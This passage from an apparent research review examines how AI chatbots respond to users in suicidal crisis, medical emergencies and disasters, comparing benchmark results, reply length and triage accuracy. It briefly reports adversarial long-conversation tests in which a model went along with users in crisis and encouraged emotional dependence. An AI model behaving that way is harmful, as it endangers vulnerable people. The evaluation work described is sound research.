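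The low agreement is a problem for other tests too. If experienced clinicians can't agree on which replies they would send, a benchmark can only measure the parts of a reply they do agree on, which tend to be easy to check, such as whether it includes a phone number. Tone, timing and what to leave out are harder to check, and they may matter as much to someone deciding whether to write a second message.

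### Older studies and companies' own tests

Results in this field go out of date quickly. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a wellbeing app maker's summary of published tests, mentions a 2025 study in which none of 29 mental health chatbots met a full standard for crisis replies. That result is best read as a record of how chatbots performed at the time. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) concludes that how carefully a developer works on safety matters more than how large the model is or whether its weights are public. That conclusion has lasted better. In DistressBench, Muse Glimmer 30B ranked third, ahead of several larger flagship models.

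In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, published the widest comparison of old and new models. It evaluated 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026, using more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled in less clear cases, such as a request for a story or role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how real people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support, which should have made the simulated users more realistic.

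Companies' own results on obvious crises are consistent with this. OpenAI, for example, reported 91% for GPT-5. The three GPT-5.6 models in DistressBench scored between 72.7% and 76.4%, but the two tests measured different things. OpenAI tested against its own rules, while the clinicians in DistressBench listed what they wanted for each person. A reply can break none of OpenAI's rules and still leave out the step that the clinician thought most important, so the lower scores don't mean that OpenAI's models got worse or that its figure was false.

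OpenAI has since made its testing easier to check by releasing an open benchmark that other researchers can run. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the benchmark, which the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, so this one also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. However, OpenAI still chose the scoring criteria.

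### Conditions that the tests leave out

Most of these tests send messages directly to the model rather than through the app. Belli and colleagues exclude pop-ups and handovers to human staff. A model may therefore lose points for not giving a helpline number even if the app would have shown one in a banner. But banners are unreliable too. In a test cited by Moen, a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how their apps differ from the bare models, the comparison someone choosing an app would need.

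Nearly all the checklists and personas also assume an English-speaking user in the United States. A model that has learned to offer 988, the American crisis line, does well on these tests but could give the same number to a student in Leeds or Nairobi, where dialing it won't reach that line.

The tests are also only three messages long, which is enough for the student to say that she is suicidal but too short for her to come to depend on the chatbot. Rein and colleagues published 20 longer conversations, each of about 40 exchanges, in which testers tried to draw Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite into bad behaviour. Eighteen contained at least one serious failing. In 15, the model went along with the person instead of responding to the crisis, and in 10 it encouraged emotional dependence. Because the testers were trying to cause these failings, the numbers are weak evidence of how often they happen to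 ordinary users.

Even a conversation of 40 exchanges takes only an evening, whereas the woman in NPR's report had talked to ChatGPT for months. A chatbot with memory can draw on all those earlier conversations in its next reply. Belli and colleagues start every conversation afresh, so their test can't show whether a chatbot the student has talked to every night since September would still encourage her to wake her flatmate.

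## Length, questions and advice in chatbot replies

A reply can contain everything on a clinician's checklist and still be hard to use. It may be too long to take in, ask several questions at once, or offer solutions before the person has explained what is wrong.

### Four models and a dementia diagnosis

Fonseca and colleagues looked for these problems in whole conversations. Their seven simulated relatives had no family or friends to support them, and each had learned that day that someone close to them had dementia. Each relative talked to four models, for a total of 28 conversations. Another model, GPT-5.4, then scored the four models' behavior.

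| Model | Words per reply | Words written per word from the relative | Premature solutions per conversation | Crisis skills (out of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 276 | 1.79 | 0.7 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 313 | 1.84 | 1.0 | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 354 | 1.88 | 0.7 | 31.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 587 | 3.26 | 4.3 | 19.6 |

All four models had the same three faults: they wrote long replies (89% were over 160 words), wrote more than the relative did, and sometimes proposed solutions before exploring the situation. The conversations averaged only about five replies, so Mistral Medium did this in most of its replies. However, GPT-5.4 recorded no case in which a model moved past an emotional disclosure without acknowledging it.

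The word counts are reliable because they don't depend on a judge. The other scores come from a single AI judge, and no clinician checked them. All four models date from 2025, and the researchers used them without the instructions and safety features of consumer apps. Mistral Medium wrote the most and scored worst, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than GPT-4.1 and scored best, so length alone doesn't explain the differences in skill.

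The simulated relatives may also have made the models look better than they would with real people. Judging by the ratios, the relatives wrote roughly 150 to 190 words at a time. Someone in shock might type only 30 words, and a 313-word reply would be about ten times as long as her message.

The study can't show that long replies do harm. A language model played the relatives, who seemed less stressed by the end whichever chatbot they used, and the chatbots did not differ reliably on this. But long replies don't tire a language model as they might tire a person. A dementia diagnosis is also a shock rather than an immediate danger to life, so relatives have more time to read a long answer.

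### How long the replies take to read

An adult reading English silently manages about 240 words a minute, or four words a second.

| Text | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Typical message from the better text-line counsellors | 16 | 4 seconds |
| Threshold for a "long" reply in the dementia study | 160 | 40 seconds |
| Longest warning in the START experiments | 230 | 58 seconds |
| Median reply in DistressBench | 320 | 1 minute 20 seconds |
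| Mistral Medium's average reply | 587 | 2 minutes 27 seconds |
| Median reply from DistressBench's top-scoring model | 747 | 3 minutes 7 seconds |

The median chatbot reply is therefore about 40% longer than the warnings that people understood best, even though each warning had to serve every reader at once. The reading times assume that people read calmly from start to finish, but a frightened person may read more slowly or stop halfway.

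Real conversations don't support a simple rule that shorter replies are better. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money or health that people had with ChatGPT and Gemini. It counted two signs of difficulty: repeating an earlier request, and saying that the chatbot's reply was confusing. The odds that people repeated a request fell by about 0.3% for each extra word in the reply, or roughly a quarter for 100 extra words. Longer replies may have answered more of the question.

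In conversations about money, longer replies were associated with less confusion when the text had a low density of nouns, verbs and adjectives, but with more confusion when the density was high. Headings, lists and bold type were associated with more repeated requests in conversations about both money and health, although in the health conversations they were also associated with less confusion. Developers can't rely on bullet points alone to make a dense reply easy to follow.

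Both signs of difficulty appear only if the person keeps typing. Someone who finds a reply too much and closes the app counts as having no difficulty, and that may be a common reaction in a crisis. People asking about a mortgage or a blood test also have a reason to persist that the student may not have.

Some users complain about length when researchers ask for feedback. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 254 adults. Some had a single session with a chatbot that helped them question painful beliefs about a past relationship, and the others only filled in surveys. Shorter replies and fewer questions per message were among the most common suggestions, though the paper gives no counts. The chatbot still seems to have helped, as distress fell over a week by 9.2 points among its users and by 3.7 among the others. The breakups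 had happened 17.8 months earlier on average, so few participants were still in the initial shock.

In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), 100 employees of a technology company worked through a stressful situation with a chatbot that led them through 11 set questions. The participants disagreed about how long the conversation should be. A fixed word limit would therefore annoy some users, but in a crisis a reply that is too brief is easier to put up with than one that is too long, because the person can ask for more.

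### Advice at the wrong time

Chatbots give advice by default. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026), an assistant gave advice in 58.9% of 3,170 simulated turns. When it judged the user to be very distressed, it explained and taught less, but it did not give advice significantly less often.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models can hold back advice when someone wants to be heard. It scored 49 models from 1 to 10 on short conversations with simulated users. The leading models scored lowest on restraint in giving advice, averaging 8.28, compared with 9.60 for safety. Part of that gap is artificial, because any conversation without signs of a crisis automatically received 10 for safety.

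Huang and colleagues compared 26 pairs of successive models and found only one large fall, so it would be too broad to claim from these results that newer models are worse at listening. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points below GPT-4.1, and GPT-5.4 later regained 1.71 of those points. Most other changes were small or were improvements. The drop was easy to miss because GPT-5's average across all nine qualities was only 0.32 points lower.

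Huang and colleagues add that the weakness is most visible in crises, but they give only one example. A 21-year-old in serious danger writes at two in the morning and says he doesn't want a "hotline slogan". Claude Opus 4.5 scored 8 for restraint, while GPT-5.4 scored 5 because it opened by telling him to stop what he was doing and contact someone. The opening may have been abrupt, but stopping and contacting someone are sensible steps for a person who might act within minutes. In an emergency, a reply can therefore score low on restraint because it gives good advice too coldly, or even because it gives good advice at all.

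The AI judge's scores also agreed only weakly with ratings by people who had taken part in real support conversations. The correlation was 0.40, or 0.15 with a method that handles tied ratings better. The large drop in scores from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is probably real, since it also appeared in other judges' scores, but differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

A smaller comparison suggests that newer models can detect crises better without giving safer advice. In the mental health conversations of *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), GPT-5-mini detected crises better than the older GPT-4o (8.95 against 8.03 out of 10), but its advice was slightly less safe (9.28 against 9.79). The gap in safety was wider in a scenario about panic attacks (7.64 against 9.68). GPT-5-mini is a smaller model, which may explain some of this.

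A chatbot can give too much advice and too little help in the same conversation. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the chat histories of 22 volunteers. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with Gemma 4 31B, an openly available model, which could remember earlier sessions. Halfway through, most of the simulated users disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. The researchers called advice premature when the model pushed longer-term steps on a user who still needed to calm down, unless the user had asked for the advice or safety required it.

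After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in calm stretches of the same conversations. The rate reached 18.4% when the user became upset and withdrew. But when users returned to the subject, 30.8% of sessions about suicidal thoughts and 66.8% of those about anxiety lacked support that clinicians expected, most often a follow-up or a plan for next steps. Plainly unhelpful behaviour appeared in fewer than 2% of sessions.

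Min and colleagues tested only one assistant, and their comparison leaves out the moments of greatest danger. But their results are a good argument against simply telling a chatbot to give less advice, because that might remove the premature suggestion about therapy but wouldn't add the missing plan.

In *Empath* (2026), an analysis of crisis counselling dialogues, texters tended to become less distressed after a human volunteer gave information, suggestions or reassurance, and slightly more distressed after a question or a paraphrase. This suggests that a long run of questions with nothing offered in return could be hard on the person answering. It doesn't show that advice should come first, because questions may bring up painful things, and volunteers may save their suggestions for people who have already calmed down.

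### Why models write this way

The most likely cause is training on human preferences. People compare two replies, and the model learns to write more like the one they choose. If raters favour replies that look thorough, the model writes more of them, even though the raters are not in distress and don't have to act on what they read. Huang and colleagues note that human ratings of conversations are biased towards length and suggest that training for helpfulness has taught models to solve problems when they should listen.

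Two results from Huang and colleagues fit this explanation. When they told GPT-5 to reflect and validate what the user said and not to advise unless asked, its restraint score rose by 3.46 points, though two other judges scored the gain nearer 1.6. GPT-5 could evidently hold back advice but didn't by default. Among the Qwen models, a model's generation also predicted the quality of its support better than its size did, which suggests that training made the difference. But many things change between generations, and Huang and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. Their experiment also concerns advice, so it is only indirect evidence about length.

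Checklists that reward each item may add another incentive. On the invented checklist for the student's message, adding one sentence with a crisis line's number would have raised the score from 70% to 100%. Longer replies also tended to score higher in DistressBench, but that doesn't show that any developer has trained a model on such a checklist.

Fear of lawsuits probably explains less of the length of replies. The referral that New York and California require takes one sentence, and most models rarely add the disclaimer that a cautious company might want. Most of the extra words in longer replies seem to express sympathy, which no law requires. Liability can also make replies shorter, since a hard stop takes few words. Companies don't publish their legal advice, so its influence is hard to judge.

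There is also a sensible reason for long replies, which is that the person may leave before seeing a second one.

### Dividing a long reply

Here is an invented reply of exactly 300 words to the student, who has written that she can't see a reason to be here tomorrow. The reply assumes the app knows she is in the United States.

> I'm so sorry you're feeling this way. It sounds as though you're carrying a great deal of pain, and I'm really glad you reached out. You're not alone, and your feelings are valid.
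>
> I'm an AI and can't replace a trained professional, but I can offer some support. If you're thinking about ending your life, please call or text 988, available 24 hours a day. If you're in immediate danger, call 911 or go to your nearest emergency room.
>
> Here are some things that may help right now:
>
> - Breathe slowly. Inhale for four seconds, hold for four and exhale for six. Repeat several times.
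> - Ground yourself. Name five things you can see, four you can touch and three you can hear.
> - Reach out. Contact a friend, relative or neighbour, even if it is late. You don't have to explain everything.
> - Make your space safer. Move anything you might use to hurt yourself out of reach, or ask someone to keep it for you.
> - Look after your body. Drink some water, eat something small and try to rest.
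>
> When things feel calmer, it may help to:
>
> - speak to a doctor, therapist or campus counsellor
> - keep a journal of your thoughts and moods
> - build a regular routine of sleep, meals and exercise
>
> Remember that intense feelings can change, even when it seems that they never will. Many people who have felt hopeless have gone on to recover and live full lives. You deserve care and support.
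>
> Would you like to tell me more about what's been happening? Are you having thoughts of suicide? Are you safe right now, and is there someone who could be with you tonight? I can also help you write a message to a friend, find a therapist or make a plan for tomorrow. I'm here for you.

The reply takes 75 seconds to read, and the question about suicide comes after 255 words, when the student already has eight suggestions to consider. She also gets four questions at once, so she could answer the first and never reach the second. No single sentence is bad, and the reply would still do well on most checklists.

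A chatbot could send the useful parts separately, changing course according to her answers.

| When to send it | Message | Words |
|---|---|---|
| At once | "I'm glad you told me. It sounds as if tonight has become very hard to bear. If you might hurt yourself tonight, call or text 988, or wake someone who can sit with you. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" | 40 |
| If she says yes | "Thank you for telling me. Is there anything near you that you might use to hurt yourself?" | 17 |
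| If there is | "Could you put it out of reach, or give it to someone, before we carry on?" | 16 |
| Once she has, or if there is nothing | "Who could be with you tonight? I can help you write them a message." | 14 |
| When someone is coming, or she has refused | "You don't have to explain it well. What has been happening?" | 11 |
| If she is still agitated | "Would it help to slow your breathing together for a minute?" | 11 |

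The first message takes ten seconds to read. It has to make sense on its own, so it keeps the crisis line, the suggestion to contact another person and the direct question. The question comes last because the user is most likely to answer it there. A counsellor might have listened for longer before asking, but they have better reason to expect another message. If the user says no, the chatbot can ask next what has been happening.

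The chatbot holds back the breathing exercise until it knows whether she needs it, and it can save the advice about a therapist until she is safe for the night. It leaves out the journal, the daily routine and most of the reassurance. It also leaves out the statement that it is an AI, which the app can display separately where the law requires it.

Dividing the reply delays advice and risks the student missing it. All six messages take 27 seconds to read, but if the student needs a minute for each answer, the last message arrives after more than five minutes. If she leaves after the first, she never sees the suggestion to put dangerous things out of reach. Adding it to the first message would take 13 words, or about three seconds of reading. This seems worthwhile when someone has said plainly that she is suicidal, but it may feel presumptuous in reply to a message as ambiguous as the student's.

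Some people would prefer a long reply. The people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed wanted practical solutions to their distress, and someone who asks for a list of ways to get through the night should get one. A person can also save a long reply and reread it the next day. Someone who has difficulty typing may find it harder to type six short answers than to read one long reply.

These short messages are an untested proposal. A developer could easily try them, since one instruction was enough to change how GPT-5 gave advice, but the instruction should probably mention length and questions. The sample instructions that Menzel and colleagues published for their breakup chatbot gave it goals for each phase but did not limit message length or the number of questions, and users complained about both. The instruction would also need an exception for emergencies. If the student writes that she has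 already hurt herself, the chatbot should tell her to call 911 before it asks her anything else.

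## Chatbots in medical emergencies

To help someone in a medical emergency, a chatbot has to recognise the emergency from a few typed words and then get a frightened person to act within the next minute. Most studies test only recognition, using written cases that nobody has to act on.

Many people ask chatbots about symptoms. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. It also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed.

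### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) reports a test of it on 60 written cases, completed within four days of the launch. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had said the problem was nothing serious. Three physicians had decided how urgently each patient needed care, and in half the cases they agreed on a single right answer. The table shows how ChatGPT Health did on those cases.

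| Right advice | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health advised less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of the emergencies. It also told 64.8% of the people who could have stayed at home to seek care they didn't need, mostly by seeing a doctor within weeks, but it sent none of them to the emergency department.

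The 51.6% figure comes from 64 responses to four emergency cases, which covered only two conditions: an asthma attack that an inhaler had not relieved, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It therefore doesn't mean that the chatbot would miss half of all emergencies. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a further 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies. It seems to recognise textbook emergencies but to do less well when the danger lies in how quickly someone could get worse. In one asthma reply, it identified an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

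Other people's opinions also influenced the advice. In cases where the physicians accepted either of two levels of care, adding a remark such as a friend's reassurance raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all the advice remained acceptable. A chatbot should still be wary if the daughter adds that her brother thinks their father is just asleep.

As mentioned earlier, ChatGPT Health's crisis banner appeared in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. In one case, it appeared for all 16 versions of the message, but for none once the researchers added normal blood test results. It also appeared more reliably for a person who had not thought of a method than for people who had. A model should therefore include the crisis line in its reply rather than rely on the app to display it.

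### How the answer format changes the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 cases and varied the format. For the four emergency cases, the under-triage rate depended heavily on how the models had to answer.

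| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Prose | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 20.8% |

In every prose answer that counted as a miss, the chatbot still told the patient to see someone the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The AI judges scored only the main recommendation, so they counted this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

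Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the 51.6% rate depends on the format, so it shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of chatbots. But they did not test ChatGPT Health, so their findings don't rule out a problem with it. People also read prose rather than letters. In 60% of the prose answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on information the model didn't have. A calm adult with a glucose meter can follow such advice, but someone struggling to breathe may not read as far as the condition that applies to them.

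The right answer is sometimes uncertain too. A physician who reviewed 23 of the prose answers rated 20 as safe, and did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

### How many false alarms to accept

A chatbot can miss an emergency because it underestimates the probability of one, or because its threshold for recommending hospital is too high. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguished these causes by asking models for the probability of an emergency in one query and for advice in another.

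Suppose that missing an emergency is R times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and that p is the probability of an emergency. Sending the person to hospital is then the better choice when

p × R > 1 − p, or p > 1 ÷ (1 + R).

If missing an emergency is as bad as sending someone to emergency care unnecessarily, the chatbot should send people whose chance of an emergency is above 50%. If a miss is five times as bad, the threshold falls to about 17%, and if it is ten times as bad, to about 9%.

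All the models Yamin and colleagues tested were good at telling which cases were more likely to be emergencies. They scored 0.95 to 0.99 on the original cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the difference in their advice therefore came from how cautious they were. By default, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94 to 100% of the emergencies and raised false alarms in 12 to 28% of the other cases. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and raised false alarms in about 10% of the other cases.

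The researchers then told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. It caught roughly 50% more emergencies without raising more false alarms. A one-sentence instruction can apparently fix much of the problem, but perhaps not all of it, because ChatGPT Health had missed more emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict. The main results also rest on the same four emergency cases.

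Here is what extra caution might cost. Suppose 1,000 people ask about their symptoms and 20 of them have an emergency.

| | Emergencies sent to hospital | Others sent to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 48%, with 10% false alarms | About 10 of 20 | 98 of 980 |
| Catches 97%, with 20% false alarms | About 19 of 20 | 196 of 980 |

The more cautious chatbot causes about ten unnecessary visits for each extra emergency it finds. That seems worthwhile for conditions that can kill within hours. But false alarms can also harm people, because they crowd emergency departments and delay care for everyone, and someone sent to hospital unnecessarily may ignore the next warning. Yamin and colleagues point out that a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight could reasonably want different thresholds.

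A chatbot should suggest phoning an emergency number more readily than going to hospital, because a call takes a minute and the call-taker can judge how serious the problem is.

Other tests of recent models are fairly encouraging. *ELICITED* (2026) used interactive cases based on health records to test for severe under-triage, which means placing one of the most urgent patients in one of the two least urgent groups. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 made this error less often than several models with downloadable weights. They were also less confident when they made it, so a developer could have them ask another question or advise more urgent care when their confidence is low. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to hospital, while the British health service's online symptom checker referred one of them to a nurse by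 phone. Both chatbots over-triaged a kidney infection. Five cases are too few to show that the chatbots are safer.

### When a question should come before an instruction

Some people describe their symptoms too vaguely for anyone to know how urgent they are. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a set of 5,000 health conversations with checklists written by physicians. Its section on emergency referrals includes clear emergencies, clear non-emergencies and cases that could be either, depending on something the user hasn't mentioned. In August 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 67% for GPT-5, but that figure covers all seven themes of the test, most of which don't concern emergencies. Hua and colleagues warn that a reply can score well on checklists like these even if it asks questions, reassures the user or escalates at the wrong time.

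CARE-Bench reveals a case in up to three stages and checks whether the chatbot's advice suits what the patient has disclosed so far. Depending on the case, the right next step is to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a routine appointment or recommend urgent care. When the right step was to ask, the 11 models tested did so only 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. Most often, the models recommended a routine appointment instead of asking.

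With that instruction, the models recognised 75.8% of the urgent cases on average. GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of the urgent cases and wrongly called 16.5% of the non-urgent cases urgent. HuatuoGPT-o1 missed 56.9% of the urgent cases, even though it was built for medicine.

These results depend on some debatable choices. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and also classified every reply, although two human reviewers agreed with 95% and 85% of the classifications they checked. The researchers also limited replies to 300 tokens, or about 225 words, which may have affected 9.1% of them. Some models that seemed not to ask may have been cut off before they could, but a frightened reader might well have stopped reading by then.

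In one example, a user wrote, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 told the user to sit down, avoid driving, drink water and eat something. It then listed more than a dozen reasons to call 911, cited two health organisations and suggested several harmless causes. Its first question came after about 164 words, or 40 seconds of reading, and several more followed. Nearly everything in the reply is sensible, but a dizzy person would struggle to work out what to do next.

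A shorter reply could be "Sit down. Do you have chest pain, trouble speaking or weakness on one side?" If the user says yes, the chatbot's next message tells them to call 911. The list of danger signs is incomplete, but if the user says no, the chatbot can ask about others.

A chatbot should ask a question first when the answer would change what the person does next and waiting for it is unlikely to hurt them, as with someone who is dizzy but able to type. Questions should not come first when an adult won't wake up, because he needs an ambulance whatever his daughter answers, and waiting could hurt him. Questions should also be relevant. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a scoring guide for emergency triage tools that patients use themselves, marks down irrelevant questions, confusing jargon and verbosity as well as wrong advice.

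### What gets lost between the person and the chatbot

In nearly all these tests, a researcher has already chosen which symptoms to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested what happens when members of the public do this themselves. They gave each of 1,298 people in Britain one of ten medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely condition and decide what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their own choice.

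| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those without one. Some people left out symptoms that turned out to matter. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but people often didn't pick it out from the other possibilities. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

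All three models are now old, and newer ones probably ask better questions and give better advice. But part of the problem was that people had to choose from several suggestions, and newer models often still give many. The participants were also calm and had the whole scenario in front of them, while the daughter has to decide what to mention as she looks at her father.

Ramaswamy and colleagues use the Oxford result to argue that ChatGPT Health would do no better with real patients than with their tidy test cases. That is likely when patients leave things out, but real patients can also answer questions, which the test did not allow. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests with scripted patient answers, so that a model can ask questions before it decides. That would be a clear improvement, although only a study with real people can show whether anyone follows the advice.

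### Instructions for first aid

There is much less evidence on whether chatbots can guide someone through first aid, and the best of it concerns CPR. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes a 2026 study. The researchers first scored ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other general chatbots on simulated emergencies, using checklists of basic and more advanced steps. They then built ChatCPR, an AI coach based on training materials for 911 dispatchers, and compared its instructions with those dispatchers gave in 12 recorded calls.

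| | Basic steps | Advanced steps |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, simulated emergencies | 90% | 70% |
| 911 dispatchers, real calls | 85% | 63% |
| ChatCPR, the same real calls | 100% | 99% |

The general chatbots scored from 79% (Gemini) to 97% (Claude and Grok) on the basic steps. Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR*, by the study's co-author John Ayers, reports that dispatchers fell furthest behind ChatCPR on steps such as checking whether the patient was responsive and explaining how deep and fast to push.

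This shows that AI can produce complete CPR instructions, but not that people would do better CPR by following them. The dispatchers were talking to panicking callers and may have left out steps to keep them doing compressions. ChatCPR only had to provide instructions, and nobody carried them out. Scoring instructions with a checklist can also favour less effective ones. In the manikin trials described earlier, people pushed deeper when told to push hard than when given a depth in centimetres.

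Ayers makes a stronger argument about delays. He reports that dispatchers take about 75 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest and that compressions start nearly three minutes into the call. An AI coach might shorten that, but the study didn't measure whether it would, and a person who opens an app before calling 911 could lose time. UC San Diego says ChatCPR is meant to support dispatchers rather than replace them, and the researchers want trials in real emergencies first.

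Chatbots can also give too many instructions. In *Evaluating large language models for myocardial infarction public health education*, Lv, Bao and colleagues (2026) put 25 questions about heart attacks to each of ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two cardiologists judged 56 of the 75 answers fully correct and four potentially harmful, including at least one from each chatbot. The potentially harmful answers were to questions about first aid, where the chatbots added instructions for severe bleeding, spinal injuries, choking and allergic reactions. Those steps are useful in other emergencies, but during a heart attack they could delay the call for an ambulance.

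The questions were general, such as what a bystander can do while waiting for an ambulance, which may have encouraged general answers. Describing a particular patient might have produced a more focused reply. None of the answers met the reading level recommended for American patients, about that of a 12-year-old, though the researchers had not asked for simple language.

Early chatbots often failed to advise calling the emergency services. *Applications of large language models in cardiovascular disease* summarises a test in which Microsoft's early Bing chatbot often didn't tell people with heart attack symptoms to call an ambulance, and sometimes gave the wrong number for their country. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* describes another test, in which Bing didn't ask for the address in 5 of 10 simulated calls where the bystander was unsure whether the patient was breathing. *Quality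 of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* (Murk, Goralnick and colleagues, 2023) found similar limitations in voice assistants and recommended calling the emergency services instead. Today's models are far better, but it is still worth checking that a chatbot gives the right emergency number in every country where it is available.

### The father on the kitchen floor

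Suppose a user in the United States types, "My dad's on the kitchen floor and won't wake up. What could be wrong?" She has asked about causes, but the chatbot should tell her what to do.

| When to send it | Message | Words |
|---|---|---|
| At once | "Call 911 now and put the phone on speaker. Say your address and that your father won't wake up. Follow their instructions, not mine." | 24 |
| If she writes that someone has answered | "Good. Stop reading and do what they say." | 8 |
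| If she can't get through | "Keep trying 911. Is he breathing normally? Gasping doesn't count." | 10 |
| If he isn't, or she is unsure | "Roll him onto his back and kneel beside his chest." | 10 |
| Once she is kneeling | "Put the heel of one hand on the centre of his chest and your other hand on top. Push hard and fast, and let his chest rise between pushes. Don't stop to answer me." | 34 |

The first message starts with the first action. It tells her to call instead of asking whether she would like to, because call-takers do better when they say "we are going to do CPR" than when they ask. The address comes next because many call-takers ask for it first, and having it ready may save a few seconds. The chatbot doesn't ask about breathing yet because the answer wouldn't change the need for an ambulance. If her father has only fainted, calling will have done little harm.

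The last sentence directs her to the call-taker. The chatbot can't hear the call, so anything it adds could contradict the call-taker or make the daughter look away from her father. If she writes again during the call, the chatbot should normally direct her back to the call-taker. But she could ask the chatbot to translate if she and the call-taker don't share a language, which Murk and colleagues list among the barriers to getting help from dispatchers.

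The later messages are for places where nobody answers the emergency call or no call-taker can teach CPR. Each gives one step, except the last, which gives two because she can't type while pushing on her father's chest. If he is breathing normally, the chatbot should tell her to stay with him, keep calling, and write immediately if his breathing changes.

Typing is a poor way to do this because she has to pick up the phone to report each finished step, and every extra exchange delays the first compression. A chatbot in voice mode would leave her hands free and could count the rhythm aloud. If text is the only option and she can't reach anyone, sending the last two messages together may be better.

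Nobody seems to have tested this sequence. Researchers could run a simple trial in which volunteers get a manikin, a phone and a chatbot that sends either these messages or its usual reply, then time how long they take to call for help and start chest compressions. This would test how well the chatbot gets people to act, which a score for recognising emergencies can't measure.

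## Chatbots in disasters

The daughter's chatbot can tell her to call 911 without looking anything up, because that advice stays the same from day to day. But whether the homeowner should leave, and by which road, depends on facts that may be only minutes old, which a language model can't have learned in training.

### What the chatbot has to find out

A chatbot can get any of the five elements of a complete warning wrong.

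| Element | What the chatbot has to know | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Which agency issued the order | It names the wrong agency or repeats a rumour |
| Hazard | What is coming, and how fast | It describes the fire as it was yesterday |
| Location | His address and the current edge of the zone | It knows only his city, or uses an old map |
| Time | Whether the order still stands, and how long he has | It reports an expired order or a false cancellation |
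| Guidance | Which road is open and which shelter has room | It invents a plausible route or shelter |

A model's training covers how wildfires behave and what to pack. The other facts it needs have to come from live data or the homeowner.

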